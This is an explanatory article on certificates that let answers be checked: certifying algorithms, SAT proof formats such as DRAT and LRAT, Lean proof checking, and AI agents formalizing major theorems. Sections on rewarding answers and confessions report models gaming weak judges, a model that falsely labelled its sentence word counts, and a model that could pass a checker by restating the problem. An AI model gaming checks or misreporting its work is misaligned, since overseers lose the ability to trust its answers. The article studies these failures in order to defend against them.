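# Training AI models to give checkable certificates with their answers

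## What is a checkable certificate, and what does it guarantee?

A certificate is output that comes with an answer and lets someone confirm the answer without redoing the work that found it. Programmers have long used certificates to catch errors in software, and researchers now train AI models to produce them. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) calls this approach certifiable machine learning. It is appealing because the check can be a few lines of arithmetic, even if the model is enormous and nobody understands how it reached the answer.

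### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a language model for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the largest whole number that divides both without remainder. The model answers 18 and adds two more numbers, 4 and −5. A short program then divides 252 and 198 by 18 and gets 14 and 11, with no remainder. It also computes 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1008 − 990 = 18. Since both checks pass, the program accepts the answer.

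The divisions show that 18 is a common divisor, but 2 and 9 are common divisors too. The 4 and the −5 show that 18 is the greatest. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 and 5 × 198, so it divides their difference, which is 18, and therefore cannot be larger than 18. The same argument works for any pair of numbers, as McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues prove in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010): if g divides a and b, and g = xa + yb for some integers x and y, then g is their greatest common divisor.

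Now suppose the model answers 9. 9 divides both 252 and 198, but the model also needs integers x and y with 252x + 198y = 9. Both 252 and 198 are multiples of 18, so 252x + 198y is always a multiple of 18, and 9 is not. No such integers exist, so the model can't find them however much computing it does. For the answer 36, suitable integers do exist (8 × 252 − 10 × 198 = 36), but the answer fails because 36 does not divide 198.

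How the model found 4 and −5 doesn't matter. The usual method is the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides with remainder repeatedly (252 = 198 + 54, then 198 = 3 × 54 + 36, then 54 = 36 + 18) and works backwards from the last line to write 18 in terms of 252 and 198. The model may have used this method or guessed. It could also have given −7 and 9, which work just as well.

### The basic terms

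The *checker*, which many papers call the verifier, is the program that accepts or rejects a certificate. The *prover* is the model, and nobody has to trust it. The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science about how a weak but reliable party can test the claims of a powerful but unreliable one.

*Soundness* is the property that no certificate, however produced, gets a false claim accepted. Namjoshi and Zuck (2025), in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, write it as a formula. For every input x, output y and certificate w,

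if V(x, y, w) is true, then (x, y) ∈ ψ,

where V is the checker and ψ is the set of input-output pairs that count as correct. The important word is "every". A sound checker holds up against a careless prover and a buggy one, and also against a malicious one with a copy of the checker's source code. Some checkers make random choices and achieve something slightly weaker, where a false claim passes with at most a small stated probability s, the soundness error. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, who also trained a small model on the divisor task, require this bound to hold even against provers with unlimited computing power. For the divisor checker s is zero.

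A checker is *complete* if every true claim in the domain has some certificate it accepts. Soundness alone is not enough, because a checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. The divisor checker is complete, since the extended Euclidean algorithm always finds a suitable pair of integers. But completeness means only that a certificate exists, not that a particular model will find it. If the model answers 18 and gives 4 and −4 as its certificate, the sum comes to 216 and the checker rejects, although 18 is right. A rejection is therefore much less informative than an acceptance.

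The set ψ is the *specification*, the exact formal statement that a certificate proves. It may differ from what the user meant. A user who needs the least common multiple of 252 and 198 but types the wrong question will get a valid certificate for a useless answer. A specification can also be too weak. If the specification for a sorting program only requires the output to be in ascending order, then 1, 2, 3 satisfies it for every input of three numbers. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Namjoshi and Zuck's certificate for this lists the input position of each output number. For example, a program that sorts 7, 3, 5 into 3, 5, 7 adds the list 2, 3, 1, because 3 was second in the input, 5 was third and 7 was first. A checker can confirm this list in a single pass.

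Finally, the *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an acceptance to guarantee anything. It includes the checker, the software and hardware that run it, and the specification. Even the divisor example has a trusted base, since the checker needs a processor that divides correctly. One version of Intel's Pentium chip sometimes divided incorrectly because its division hardware had an incomplete lookup table.

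### Certifying algorithms

Much of the practical work on certificates goes back to a bug in LEDA, a popular library of programs for problems about networks (graphs) and geometry. One program tested whether a graph is planar, meaning that you can draw it without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher, who ran LEDA, a graph that the program had reported as non-planar, together with a drawing of it without crossings. They needed some days to find the mistake. The algorithm had a well-known proof of correctness, but the programmer had made an error in implementing it. Users had no way to notice the error because the program answered only "no".

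Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should prove its answers in a form the user can easily check. McConnell and colleagues call a program that does this a *certifying algorithm*. For an input x, it returns an answer y and a certificate w, and a checker uses all three to confirm that y is correct. The repaired planarity test returns a crossing-free layout when the answer is yes. When the answer is no, it returns a part of the graph that has one of two known shapes that cannot be drawn without a crossing. To check a "no" answer, the user only needs the easy fact that a graph containing one of these shapes cannot be planar. The user does not need theKuratowski-type converse, a famous theorem with a difficult proof, that every non-planar graph contains one of them. Similarly, someone who checks 4 and −5 need not know that a suitable pair always exists.

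A check is worthwhile only if it takes less work than finding the answer, because otherwise, as Amit and colleagues point out, the checker could do the whole computation itself. The LEDA program for maximum matchings (pairing up as many nodes of a graph as possible) has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. It must also be easy for a person to see why passing the check makes the answer correct. McConnell and colleagues therefore rule out using a complete log of the program's run as the certificate. A log is easy to replay, but it may faithfully record the run of a faulty program, so the user would need a separate proof that the program is correct. They admit that "easy" has no strict mathematical definition, and that what counts as a certifying algorithm is partly a matter of taste.

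The check also has to be independent of the prover. Namjoshi and Zuck define a certificate purely in terms of the specification, so one sorting checker works for every sorting program, and several people can write their own checkers for the same certificate. The checker also needs its own copy of the input. If a greatest-common-divisor checker read the two numbers from the model's reply instead of the user's request, a model could answer 36, restate the problem as 252 and 180, and give 3 and −4 as the coefficients. The arithmetic would be correct (756 − 720 = 36), and 36 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 180, but the user asked about different numbers.

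Checking each result can protect users even when nobody has proved that the program is correct, as a case from 2026 shows. The standard library of the programming language Go uses a version of the extended Euclidean algorithm to generate RSA keys for encryption. Comments in the code justified it by pointing to a computer-checked proof for a similar program in BoringSSL, Google's cryptography library. Arquint (2026), in *GCD*, found that the Go code departed from the BoringSSL version in two ways, each of which broke the proof. The code's author and three reviewers had missed both. Even so, a wrong result could not have led to a wrong key, because the key-generation code tests the result before using it and returns an error if the test fails. Arquint then proved that the existing Go code does give correct results.

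### One answer and the average answer

An acceptance covers only one answer. As McConnell and colleagues point out, the same program may still fail on the next input. An AI model's accuracy score is good evidence of how it performs in general, but it can't show whether a particular answer is correct. In an example from Amit and colleagues, a student named Bob asks a model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he can't tell whether his question is among the 10% it gets wrong. With a certificate and a sound checker he could find out, and if the checker rejected the answer, he could ask again or try a better model.

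Averages still matter for describing the model. Amit and colleagues define *verifiability* as the share of inputs on which a model gives an answer and a certificate that the checker accepts. If verifiability is β and the soundness error is s, the model's accuracy is at least β − s. So a model with a verifiability of 90% and a checker that accepts a wrong answer at most one time in a thousand must be right at least 89.9% of the time. The checker also tests each answer separately, so the user learns which ones passed as well as the average. The divisor checker never accepts a wrong answer, even from a model with a verifiability of 1%, though it rejects the other 99% of that model's answers.

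### Explanations, confidence scores and self-reports

A language model's explanation of its answer can look like a certificate. For example, a model might output, "Dividing 252 and 198 by 9 gives 28 and 22, which have no common factor, so the greatest common divisor is 9." This is fluent and mostly true, but 28 and 22 are both even, which is easy to miss in a hurry. Unlike a certificate, a plausible explanation can exist for a false answer. Amit and colleagues warn that a model may produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, and may fail to produce a good one for a right answer. The reader may also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts a person reviewing a model's answer with the verifier in classical theory, which is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly.

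A confidence score gives the checker even less to check. A model can print "95% sure" next to 9 as easily as next to 18. At best, the scores are well calibrated, so 95% of the answers with that label are right, but the user still has only an average and can't tell whether a particular answer is right.

Developers have also trained models to report their own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, after its main answer, writes a report on whether it followed its instructions. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty, and nothing in the report lowers the reward for the main answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. That is useful for monitoring, but it is an error rate on a particular set of tests, and no sound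 checker verifies any single confession. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asked for a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model printed "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences without making the counts right, then admitted this in its report. A program can check this instruction by counting words, so no confession is needed, but most instructions have no such test.

### Rewarding answers that pass

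In reinforcement learning, a model answers a prompt, the answer gets a score, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score typically comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* replaces the people and the reward model with a program. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual loop: draw a question, have the model generate several candidate answers, run the checker on each one, record 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and update the model toward the answers that passed. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), rare rewards then replace noisy human preferences as the main difficulty in training, since a model may try many answers before one passes. The method does not require certificates.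 For a mathematics problem, the program often just compares the model's final answer with a stored one. That comparison can't help a later user whose question has no stored answer, whereas a certificate checker works both in training and for that user.

All of these methods reward whatever the judge accepts, and a fallible judge accepts some wrong answers. This creates *appearance-optimization*, training pressure to look right to the judge whether or not the answer is right. OpenAI deliberately produced it by training a model against the scores of a weaker one. The model's accuracy rose according to the weak judge but fell according to a stronger evaluator. Arunkumar V and Gandhudi (2026) argue in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that outside mathematics and code, the checker usually stands in for the real goal and nobody measures how well it matches that goal, so a developer who sees the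 reward rising cannot tell whether the model is improving or exploiting the checker.

Using a program as the judge does not remove the problem by itself. If the divisor checker tested only whether the answer divides both numbers, a model could get full reward by answering 1 to every question. If the checker also requires integers x and y with xa + yb equal to the answer, answering 1 earns reward only when 1 is correct. The hope behind training models to give certificates is that, if only correct answers can pass, training models to look right will also train them to be right. This holds only as far as the checker is sound and the specification matches what people wanted.

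## How does a solver prove that a problem has no solution?

Some of the largest certificates ever checked come from SAT solvers, which are programs for the Boolean satisfiability problem. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to each variable makes a formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of alternatives, called literals. For example, the clause (a or not b) has the literals "a" and "not b". An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal true in every clause. Chip designers and railway engineers use SAT solvers to look for faults in their designs, and mathematicians use them on problems with too many cases to work through by hand.

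The two possible answers need very different certificates. For a "yes", the certificate is the assignment, and the checker only has to check it against each clause. For example, *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) gives five lists that together contain every number from 1 to 207 exactly once, with no list containing two different numbers and their sum. A solver had to search for these lists, but a reader can check them by adding 10,609 pairs of numbers.

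A "no" answer means that no assignment satisfies the formula. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments, so with a hundred variables a checker can't try them all. The solver has to supply an argument that rules out many assignments at a time.

### A proof about four clauses

Take this formula:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

Each clause rules out one of the four possible assignments, so none of them satisfies the formula. A solver can prove this in two lines. The first is the clause "a", and the second is the empty clause, which no assignment can make true because it has no literals.

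The checker tests each line by *reverse unit propagation*. It assumes that the new clause is false and derives forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction or no more follow. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one is forced to be true.

For the first line, the checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true. These values contradict clause 2, which requires a to be true or b to be false, so the checker accepts "a" and adds it to the list as clause 5.

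The second line is the empty clause, which is always false, so the checker has nothing to suppose. Clause 5 forces a to be true, clause 3 then forces b to be true, and clause 4 is then false. The checker accepts the empty clause and reports that the formula has no satisfying assignment.

*Practical SAT Solving* (Iser and Schreiber, 2025) explains why this is sound. If assuming the new clause is false leads to a contradiction, then every assignment that satisfies the existing clauses also satisfies the new one. So an assignment that satisfied the original formula would satisfy every clause in the proof, including the empty clause. No assignment can satisfy the empty clause, so the original formula has no solution.

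If clause 4 were missing, setting both a and b to true would satisfy the formula. The checker would still accept "a", but on the second line it would force a and b to be true, find no false clause, and reject. The checker can also reject a correct answer. If the solver skips "a" and offers the empty clause straight away, the checker rejects it because the original four clauses don't force any values. A neural network could have written the two lines instead of the solver.

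### The DRAT format

Solvers produce such proofs almost as a by-product. A modern SAT solver guesses values and follows the forced consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it derives a new clause that keeps it from repeating the same mistake. Fleury (2024) reports in *SAT solvers* that solvers derive thousands of new clauses per second. To log a proof, the solver writes each of these clauses to a file. It later deletes most of them to save memory, and logs each deletion with a "d" in front. The checker doesn't need to test deletions, because removing a clause can only make a formula easier to satisfy.

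Some useful steps do not follow from the formula. For example, if two colors are interchangeable, a solver can fix the color of one item in advance. This discards half of the solutions but leaves at least one if any existed. The standard proof format, DRAT (deletion resolution asymmetric tautology), can express such steps, sometimes by breaking them into many smaller ones.

DRAT also allows a new clause C that does not follow from the existing clauses, if C contains a literal x that passes a further test. For every existing clause D that contains "not x", the checker combines the literals of C and D, leaves out "not x", and runs reverse unit propagation on the result. If every combined clause passes, adding C cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. If an assignment satisfies the old clauses but not C, switching x to true satisfies C and can only affect the truth of an old clause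 D if D contains "not x". Before the switch, the combined clause was true because it follows from the old clauses, and every literal of C was false. Some literal of D other than "not x" was therefore true, and it remains true after the switch. For example, the clause "a" does not follow from the formula (a or b), since b alone could be true. But no clause contains "not a", so there is nothing to test, and setting a to true satisfies both clauses.

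### Hints and checkers that are themselves proved correct

DRAT proofs are easy to write but slow to check. The file lists the new clauses but not the earlier clauses that lead to each contradiction, so the checker has to search for them. According to Iser and Schreiber, checking a DRAT proof takes about as long on average as solving the problem. Fleury notes that it sometimes takes longer.

In 2017 Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, introduced a format called LRAT that removes the search. LRAT numbers the clauses and adds hints, which are the numbers of the clauses the checker needs, in the order it needs them. With 1 standing for a and 2 for b, the proof for the four-clause formula becomes:

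```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

A 0 marks the end of each list. The first line adds clause 5, whose only literal is a, with clauses 1 and 2 as hints. The checker assumes that a is false, confirms that clause 1 forces b, and confirms that clause 2 is then false. The second line adds clause 6, which is empty, with clauses 5, 3 and 4 as hints. If a hinted clause neither forces a literal nor becomes false, the checker rejects the proof. Hints make the files larger, but Iser and Schreiber report that checking is often at least ten times faster.

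The checker also becomes simple enough for people to prove it correct. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built one checker in Coq and another in ACL2, two systems for writing proofs that a computer verifies step by step. They proved that the ACL2 checker is sound. An ordinary program called drat-trim converts DRAT into LRAT and finds the hints. Nobody has to trust this program, because bad hints can only make the checker reject the proof.

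The researchers tried both checkers on 225 proofs from competition problems. The ACL2 checker accepted 212 of them, 205 gigabytes in total, in just under 17 hours of processor time. The Coq checker was much slower and needed almost three weeks for 88 gigabytes. The ACL2 checker also rejected 11 proofs that drat-trim had processed without reporting an error. The researchers inspected the smallest of these by hand and confirmed that they were invalid.

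Checkers have improved since. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, timed several of them on the same two certificates, both for problems about coloring networks:

| Checker | Proved correct? | 276 MB certificate | 58.7 GB certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrat-check | no | 2.8 seconds | 10.8 minutes |
| lrat_isa | yes | 0.8 seconds | not tested |
| cake_lpr | yes | 12.7 seconds | 43 minutes |

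The lrat_isa checker had the advantage of a compact binary file, but its time shows that a checker can be proved correct and still be fast. The solver took 294 minutes to produce the larger certificate, and checking it with cake_lpr added about 15% to the total time.

Fleury and colleagues also extended CaDiCaL, a leading solver, to write the LRAT hints itself. The main slowdown comes from writing such large files to disk. Iser and Schreiber describe avoiding this by feeding the proof straight from the solver into a checker that runs alongside it. This hardly slows the solver down, but it leaves no certificate for anyone else to check.

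### Why solvers had to prove their answers

In 2010 Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere tested SAT solvers by fuzzing, which means running a program on many random inputs. As Fleury recounts, they found bugs in nearly all of the solvers. Some bugs caused crashes or produced assignments that did not satisfy the formula, and others made the solver give the wrong answer. A user can easily catch a wrong "yes" by checking the assignment against the formula, but a wrong "no" leaves the user with nothing to inspect, as with LEDA's planarity test.

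The SAT Competition, where researchers compare their solvers, first offered optional tracks for proofs in 2007, according to *Trusting SAT Solvers / Proofs* (Biere, 2022). In 2013 the competition made proofs mandatory for "no" answers in its main track, and a "no" now counts only if a checker accepts its proof. Biere adds that the requirement keeps competitors from taking unsound shortcuts to gain speed.

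Other ways to gain confidence in a solver's answer have weaknesses. Users can run two solvers and compare their answers, but many solvers have very similar core code, and Fleury points out that a compiler bug can also produce a wrong answer, as one did at the 2013 competition. Researchers can also prove the solver itself correct, as Fleury did with IsaSAT, but IsaSAT still solves fewer problems than the best unverified solvers. Bjørner, Heule and colleagues add in *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning*, the report of a June 2025 seminar, that even a verified solver can give a wrong answer if the hardware fails during a long computation. A proof checker would catch that error too.

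IsaSAT also showed that a correct solver can write a bad certificate. If a variable never appears with "not" in front of it in the original clauses, the solver can safely set it to true, and Fleury had proved this step correct. But DRAT does not distinguish original clauses from ones the solver has learned, so the checker could reject the step if a learned clause contained the variable with "not". This happened at the competition, where IsaSAT's proof failed even though its answer was right.

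### The Pythagorean triples proof

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) used a SAT solver to settle a question for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100. Graham asked whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two parts so that neither part contains a Pythagorean triple, which is a set of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule and colleagues proved that the numbers up to 7824 can be split this way but the numbers up to 7825 cannot.

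The translation into clauses assigns each number i a variable xᵢ, which is true if i belongs to the first part and false if it belongs to the second. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two clauses, (x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅), which together prevent all three numbers from being in the same part. The triples up to 7825 give 18,944 clauses in total.

To show that no assignment satisfies the formula, the researchers first simplified it. Since the two parts are interchangeable, they put the number 2520 in the first part. They then split the problem into a million cases, each of which assigns some of the numbers to parts, and the solver refuted each case separately. The full proof therefore justifies the simplifications, refutes the million cases, and shows that the cases cover every possibility.

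Solving took about 35,000 processor hours, or about two days on a cluster with 800 cores. Checking took another 16,000 processor hours. The DRAT proof fills almost 200 terabytes, which is too much to distribute. The researchers instead published a 68-gigabyte description of the cases, from which anyone could regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours. Szeider found that the download link was dead by August 2026.

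A person can follow a small part of the result. A split is valid if neither part contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². Every valid split of the numbers up to 7824 that has 2520 in the first part also has 5180 and 5865 there, and has 625 and 7800 in the second part. Since 5180² + 5865² = 7825², 7825 cannot go in the first part, and since 625² + 7800² = 7825², it cannot go in the second. A reader can check this arithmetic in a minute, but the claim about every valid split depends on the computer's search. Heule and colleagues leave open whether a shorter, readable proof exists. More generally, nobody has found a proof format in which every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof.

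*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) shows that the whole numbers from 1 to 160 can be colored with five colors so that no a, b and a + b all have the same color, but the numbers from 1 to 161 cannot. A solver can find a coloring up to 160 in less than a minute, but proving that none exists up to 161 took more than 14 years of processor time. The compressed LRAT proof is 2.18 petabytes. Producing it in that format took about 20.5 processor years, and verifying it with a checker that had been proved correct in ACL2 took another 15.6.

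The check saved no work in this case, but it was worthwhile because people could trust a small program that had been proved correct instead of a heavily optimized solver running thousands of copies in parallel.

### Beyond yes-or-no problems

Many practical problems ask for the best solution, such as the cheapest schedule. Bjørner and colleagues write that even the best optimization solvers sometimes return "solutions" that violate the constraints, or wrongly claim that a solution is optimal. A certificate of optimality needs a solution with some cost k and a proof that no solution costs less. This proof again shows that something does not exist, but clauses are a clumsy way to reason about costs.

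The VeriPB format instead uses inequalities between sums of variables that are either 0 or 1. Suppose a town has three fire stations and must keep at least one of any two open. Let x, y and z be 1 if the first, second and third stations, respectively, are open, and 0 otherwise. The constraints are then x + y ≥ 1, y + z ≥ 1 and x + z ≥ 1. Adding them gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3, and dividing by 2 gives x + y + z ≥ 1.5. The left side is a whole number, so it must be at least 2. Opening the first two stations satisfies all three constraints, so two is the minimum. A checker can confirm each addition, division and rounding step from the inequalities alone.

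At the 2025 seminar, Wietze Koops presented a VeriPB toolchain for two leading optimization solvers that logs and checks proofs at speeds close to those for SAT. The open-source optimization program SCIP can now compute with exact numbers instead of rounded ones and log a proof of most steps. In 2024, a competition for programs that look for design faults in computer chips required certificates in one track, and the winner produced them and still beat the previous best programs.

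Certificates become harder to check as the reasoning gets more complex. The solver cvc5 handles integers, text and other data as well as true-or-false values, and it can now prove its answers for all its mainstream features. But its checker has around 10,000 lines of code, and its proof rules take 6,500 more to define, so users have far more to trust than with LRAT. Erika Ábrahám told the seminar that a solution to this difficulty still seemed completely out of reach for problems about polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers.

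Vendors of optimization software also have little commercial incentive to add proofs. Ambros Gleixner, who works on the solver SCIP, observed that customers mainly want a good solution quickly and do not know of any problems with the software. He suggested starting with uses where correctness matters to outsiders, such as matching kidney donors with patients.

### From verdicts to theorems

An LRAT checker normally outputs only "accepted" or "rejected", but a mathematician who wants to build on the result needs a theorem inside a proof assistant such as Lean. Szeider's tool, lrat-catcher, creates that theorem. Lean already includes an LRAT checker, along with a proof that a formula has no satisfying assignment if the checker accepts a certificate for it. The tool runs this checker on a certificate while the solver is still writing it. If the checker accepts, Lean records a theorem about that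 exact formula. On the 276 MB certificate, this took about 15 times as much processor time as lrat_isa. Szeider also damaged the inputs in 13 ways, for example by changing a single digit or cutting off the end of a certificate, and Lean produced no theorem in any of these cases.

One of the resulting theorems is that any red and blue coloring of the numbers from 1 to 312 contains three evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones, and that 312 is the smallest number for which this holds. The solvers produced 25.9 terabytes of certificates, but Szeider did not have to store any of them. Solving took 4,045 processor hours and checking took 1,087. Another theorem confirmed a correction to one count of the ways to place queens so that they attack every square of a 16-by-16 chessboard. The count is 371, but the standard online encyclopedia of integer sequences still listed 43.

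The largest experiment concerned the result that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Szeider's tool checked 174 terabytes of certificates without a failure. But this run used an early version of the tool, which recorded the outcomes as assumptions that contradict one another, and one can prove anything from contradictory assumptions. Szeider therefore does not claim that the run proved the theorem. Fixing the problem would mean solving all the cases again.

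Running a checker faster in Lean also means trusting more software. Lean can evaluate a checker inside its small trusted core, which gives users nothing more to trust, but *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) notes that this method is intended for small computations. For larger ones, Lean runs the checker as compiled code, and users also have to trust the compiler, which nobody has proved correct. Szeider's tool and its counterpart for VeriPB proofs, described in *PBLean* (Szeider, 2026), both work this way.

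### Checking the translation

An LRAT checker can confirm that a list of clauses has no solution, but not that the clauses match the original question. Suppose a bug in the program that wrote the Pythagorean clauses had made it treat 5, 12 and 14 as a triple. The extra clauses would have ruled out some valid splits, so the formula might have had no solution even though the real problem had one. In that case, the solver's proof would still have been valid, but the conclusion about triples would have been false.

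Leaving out a real triple would do less damage. If the shorter list of clauses has no solution, the full problem has none either. A "yes" could be wrong, since the solver might put all three numbers of the missing triple on the same side, but anyone can check the proposed split against the definition of a triple. Translation errors are dangerous when they make a problem stricter than it should be and lead to a "no".

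Heule and colleagues kept their translation program to 19 lines so that people could check it by hand. For the Schur problem, Heule did the same with a program of about a dozen lines, and translation was the only step he did not verify with a theorem prover. To guard against errors in reading the formula, he had the ACL2 checker print the clauses it had read and used a standard file-comparison program to compare them with the original. Fleury and colleagues found such errors when they reran old solvers on modern computers. Some solvers had ignored part of the input file and so solved a different problem.

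*The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) distinguishes whether the translation of a problem into clauses is right in principle from whether the program implements it correctly, and argues that the first is impossible to guarantee formally. Szeider's method partly addresses this by stating the mathematical problem and writing the translation program in Lean, then proving that if the clauses have no solution, the mathematical statement is true. For one problem about large graphs, the argument justifying the solver's use of symmetry took around 2,000 lines. A faulty translation would make the Lean proof fail, but a person still has to read the mathematical statement and decide whether it expresses the intended question.

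## How does a proof assistant check a model's mathematics?

A SAT proof can settle only questions that can be written as a finite list of clauses. Fermat's Last Theorem is a claim about all positive whole numbers, so no such list can express it. For mathematics in general, people use *proof assistants* such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle, which provide a formal language for definitions, statements and proofs, and check every step of a proof.

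A person or a model first writes the statement in the proof assistant's formal language. Then a person, an automatic procedure or a model searches for a proof. In Lean, a successful search produces a *proof object*, which spells out the whole argument and serves as the certificate. Finally, a small, fixed program called the *kernel* checks that the proof object proves the statement.

### A theorem, line by line

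Here is a very small theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces any two propositions p and q, and an assumption h that p and q both hold. The claim that q and p both hold comes after the second-to-last colon, and ":= by" starts the proof.

The other three lines are *tactics*, commands for building the proof. "constructor" splits the goal "q and p" into two goals, first q and then p. "exact h.right" proves q with the right half of h, and "exact h.left" proves p with the left half.

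The kernel never sees these commands. Lean runs them, and they build this proof object:

```
fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

This is a short program. Programming languages give each piece of data a type, such as "number" or "text", and Lean treats a proposition as a type whose values are its proofs. So h has type "p and q". The function And.intro takes proofs of two propositions and returns a proof of both. The kernel works out that h.right has type q and h.left has type p, so the program returns a value of type "q and p". This is the type the statement requires, so the kernel accepts the proof. If a model had put h.left first, the result would have had type "p and q", and the kernel would have rejected it.

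Longer proofs work the same way. A proof about every whole number is a function that takes a number and returns a proof for that number. A proof that something exists is a pair containing the thing and a proof that it has the right property. For example, a proof that 18 divides 252 consists of 14 and a proof that 252 = 18 × 14, which the kernel confirms by multiplying. Logicians call this match between proofs and typed programs the Curry–Howard correspondence.

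### Why nobody has to trust the search

As with SAT proofs, it doesn't matter how a person, program or model found the proof. Tactics can be large programs that run long searches, and they may have bugs. But a buggy tactic can only fail or build a bad proof object, which the kernel rejects.

An older design gets this protection without storing a proof object. In the 1970s Robin Milner and colleagues built LCF (Logic for Computable Functions), in which a theorem is a value of a protected data type. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that other code can obtain such values only by calling a small collection of trusted functions. One function might take the theorems "p" and "if p then q" and return the theorem "q". A tactic is a program that calls these functions. Even if it calls them in a useless order, it can't create a theorem that they don't justify. Isabelle still follows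 this design.

LCF's theorems exist only inside the running program, so an outsider who wants to check one has to rerun the whole proof in the same system. Lean users can save a proof object, send it to someone else, and have a different program check it.

Neither design helps if the trusted part is wrong. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, therefore argues in *Who Watches the Provers?* (March 2026) for small kernels and for having several independent ones. People can read a small kernel in full and write their own from the same rules. If two teams write kernels separately, a false theorem gets past both only if one proof exploits a fault in each.

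A model's proof file also poses a practical risk because it can contain code that runs while Lean builds the proof. The Lean reference manual describes a tool, comparator, that deals with this risk. The user writes the theorem statement in a separate file. Comparator builds the model's proof in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the computer, and exports the proof object. Outside the sandbox, it runs the object through the kernel and confirms that the theorem matches the user's statement.

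### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles spent a year fixing it, partly with Richard Taylor. The 129-page proof appeared in 1995. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalize a proof in Lean, with funding until 2029.

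In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude attempt the same thing, and Claude finished in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents (copies of the model working in parallel) produced about six billion tokens of output. A person wrote the one-line statement of the theorem. After that, people occasionally suggested priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics or Lean code. The agents did build on human work, including Mathlib (Lean's main community library) and 106 files adapted from Buzzard's project and one other.

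The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform with a shared graph of statements. An agent could post several simpler statements, prove a theorem from them, and leave them for other agents to prove later. Lean checked each proof separately against only the statements it used, so the agents could work on many parts at once.

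A weakness of this approach is that an agent may post a simpler statement that is false. Lean will not accept a proof of it, but agents can waste a lot of time on it and on everything that depends on it. Other agents therefore usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the last day a reviewing agent approved a false lemma. A second agent then found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about.

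The platform marked the theorem as proved on the evening of 17 August. At that point Lean had only checked each piece separately, which can't rule out two theorems each relying on the other. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning and built them as a single project the day after. They then ran comparator, which replayed the entire proof through Lean's kernel. They also ran nanoda, an independent version of the kernel in the programming language Rust, and it accepted every declaration.

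### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations in which combining any two gives a third, and each can be undone. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Every finite group breaks down into *simple* groups, which do not break down any further. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of them, made up of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

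About a hundred mathematicians proved over several decades that the list is complete. Their proof is about 15,000 pages long, although Scientific American reported in 2015 that some people put it closer to 10,000. The mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was finished, but one gap remained until 2004, and filling it took more than 1,200 pages.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of the whole proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. People were more involved than in the Fermat project. They gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

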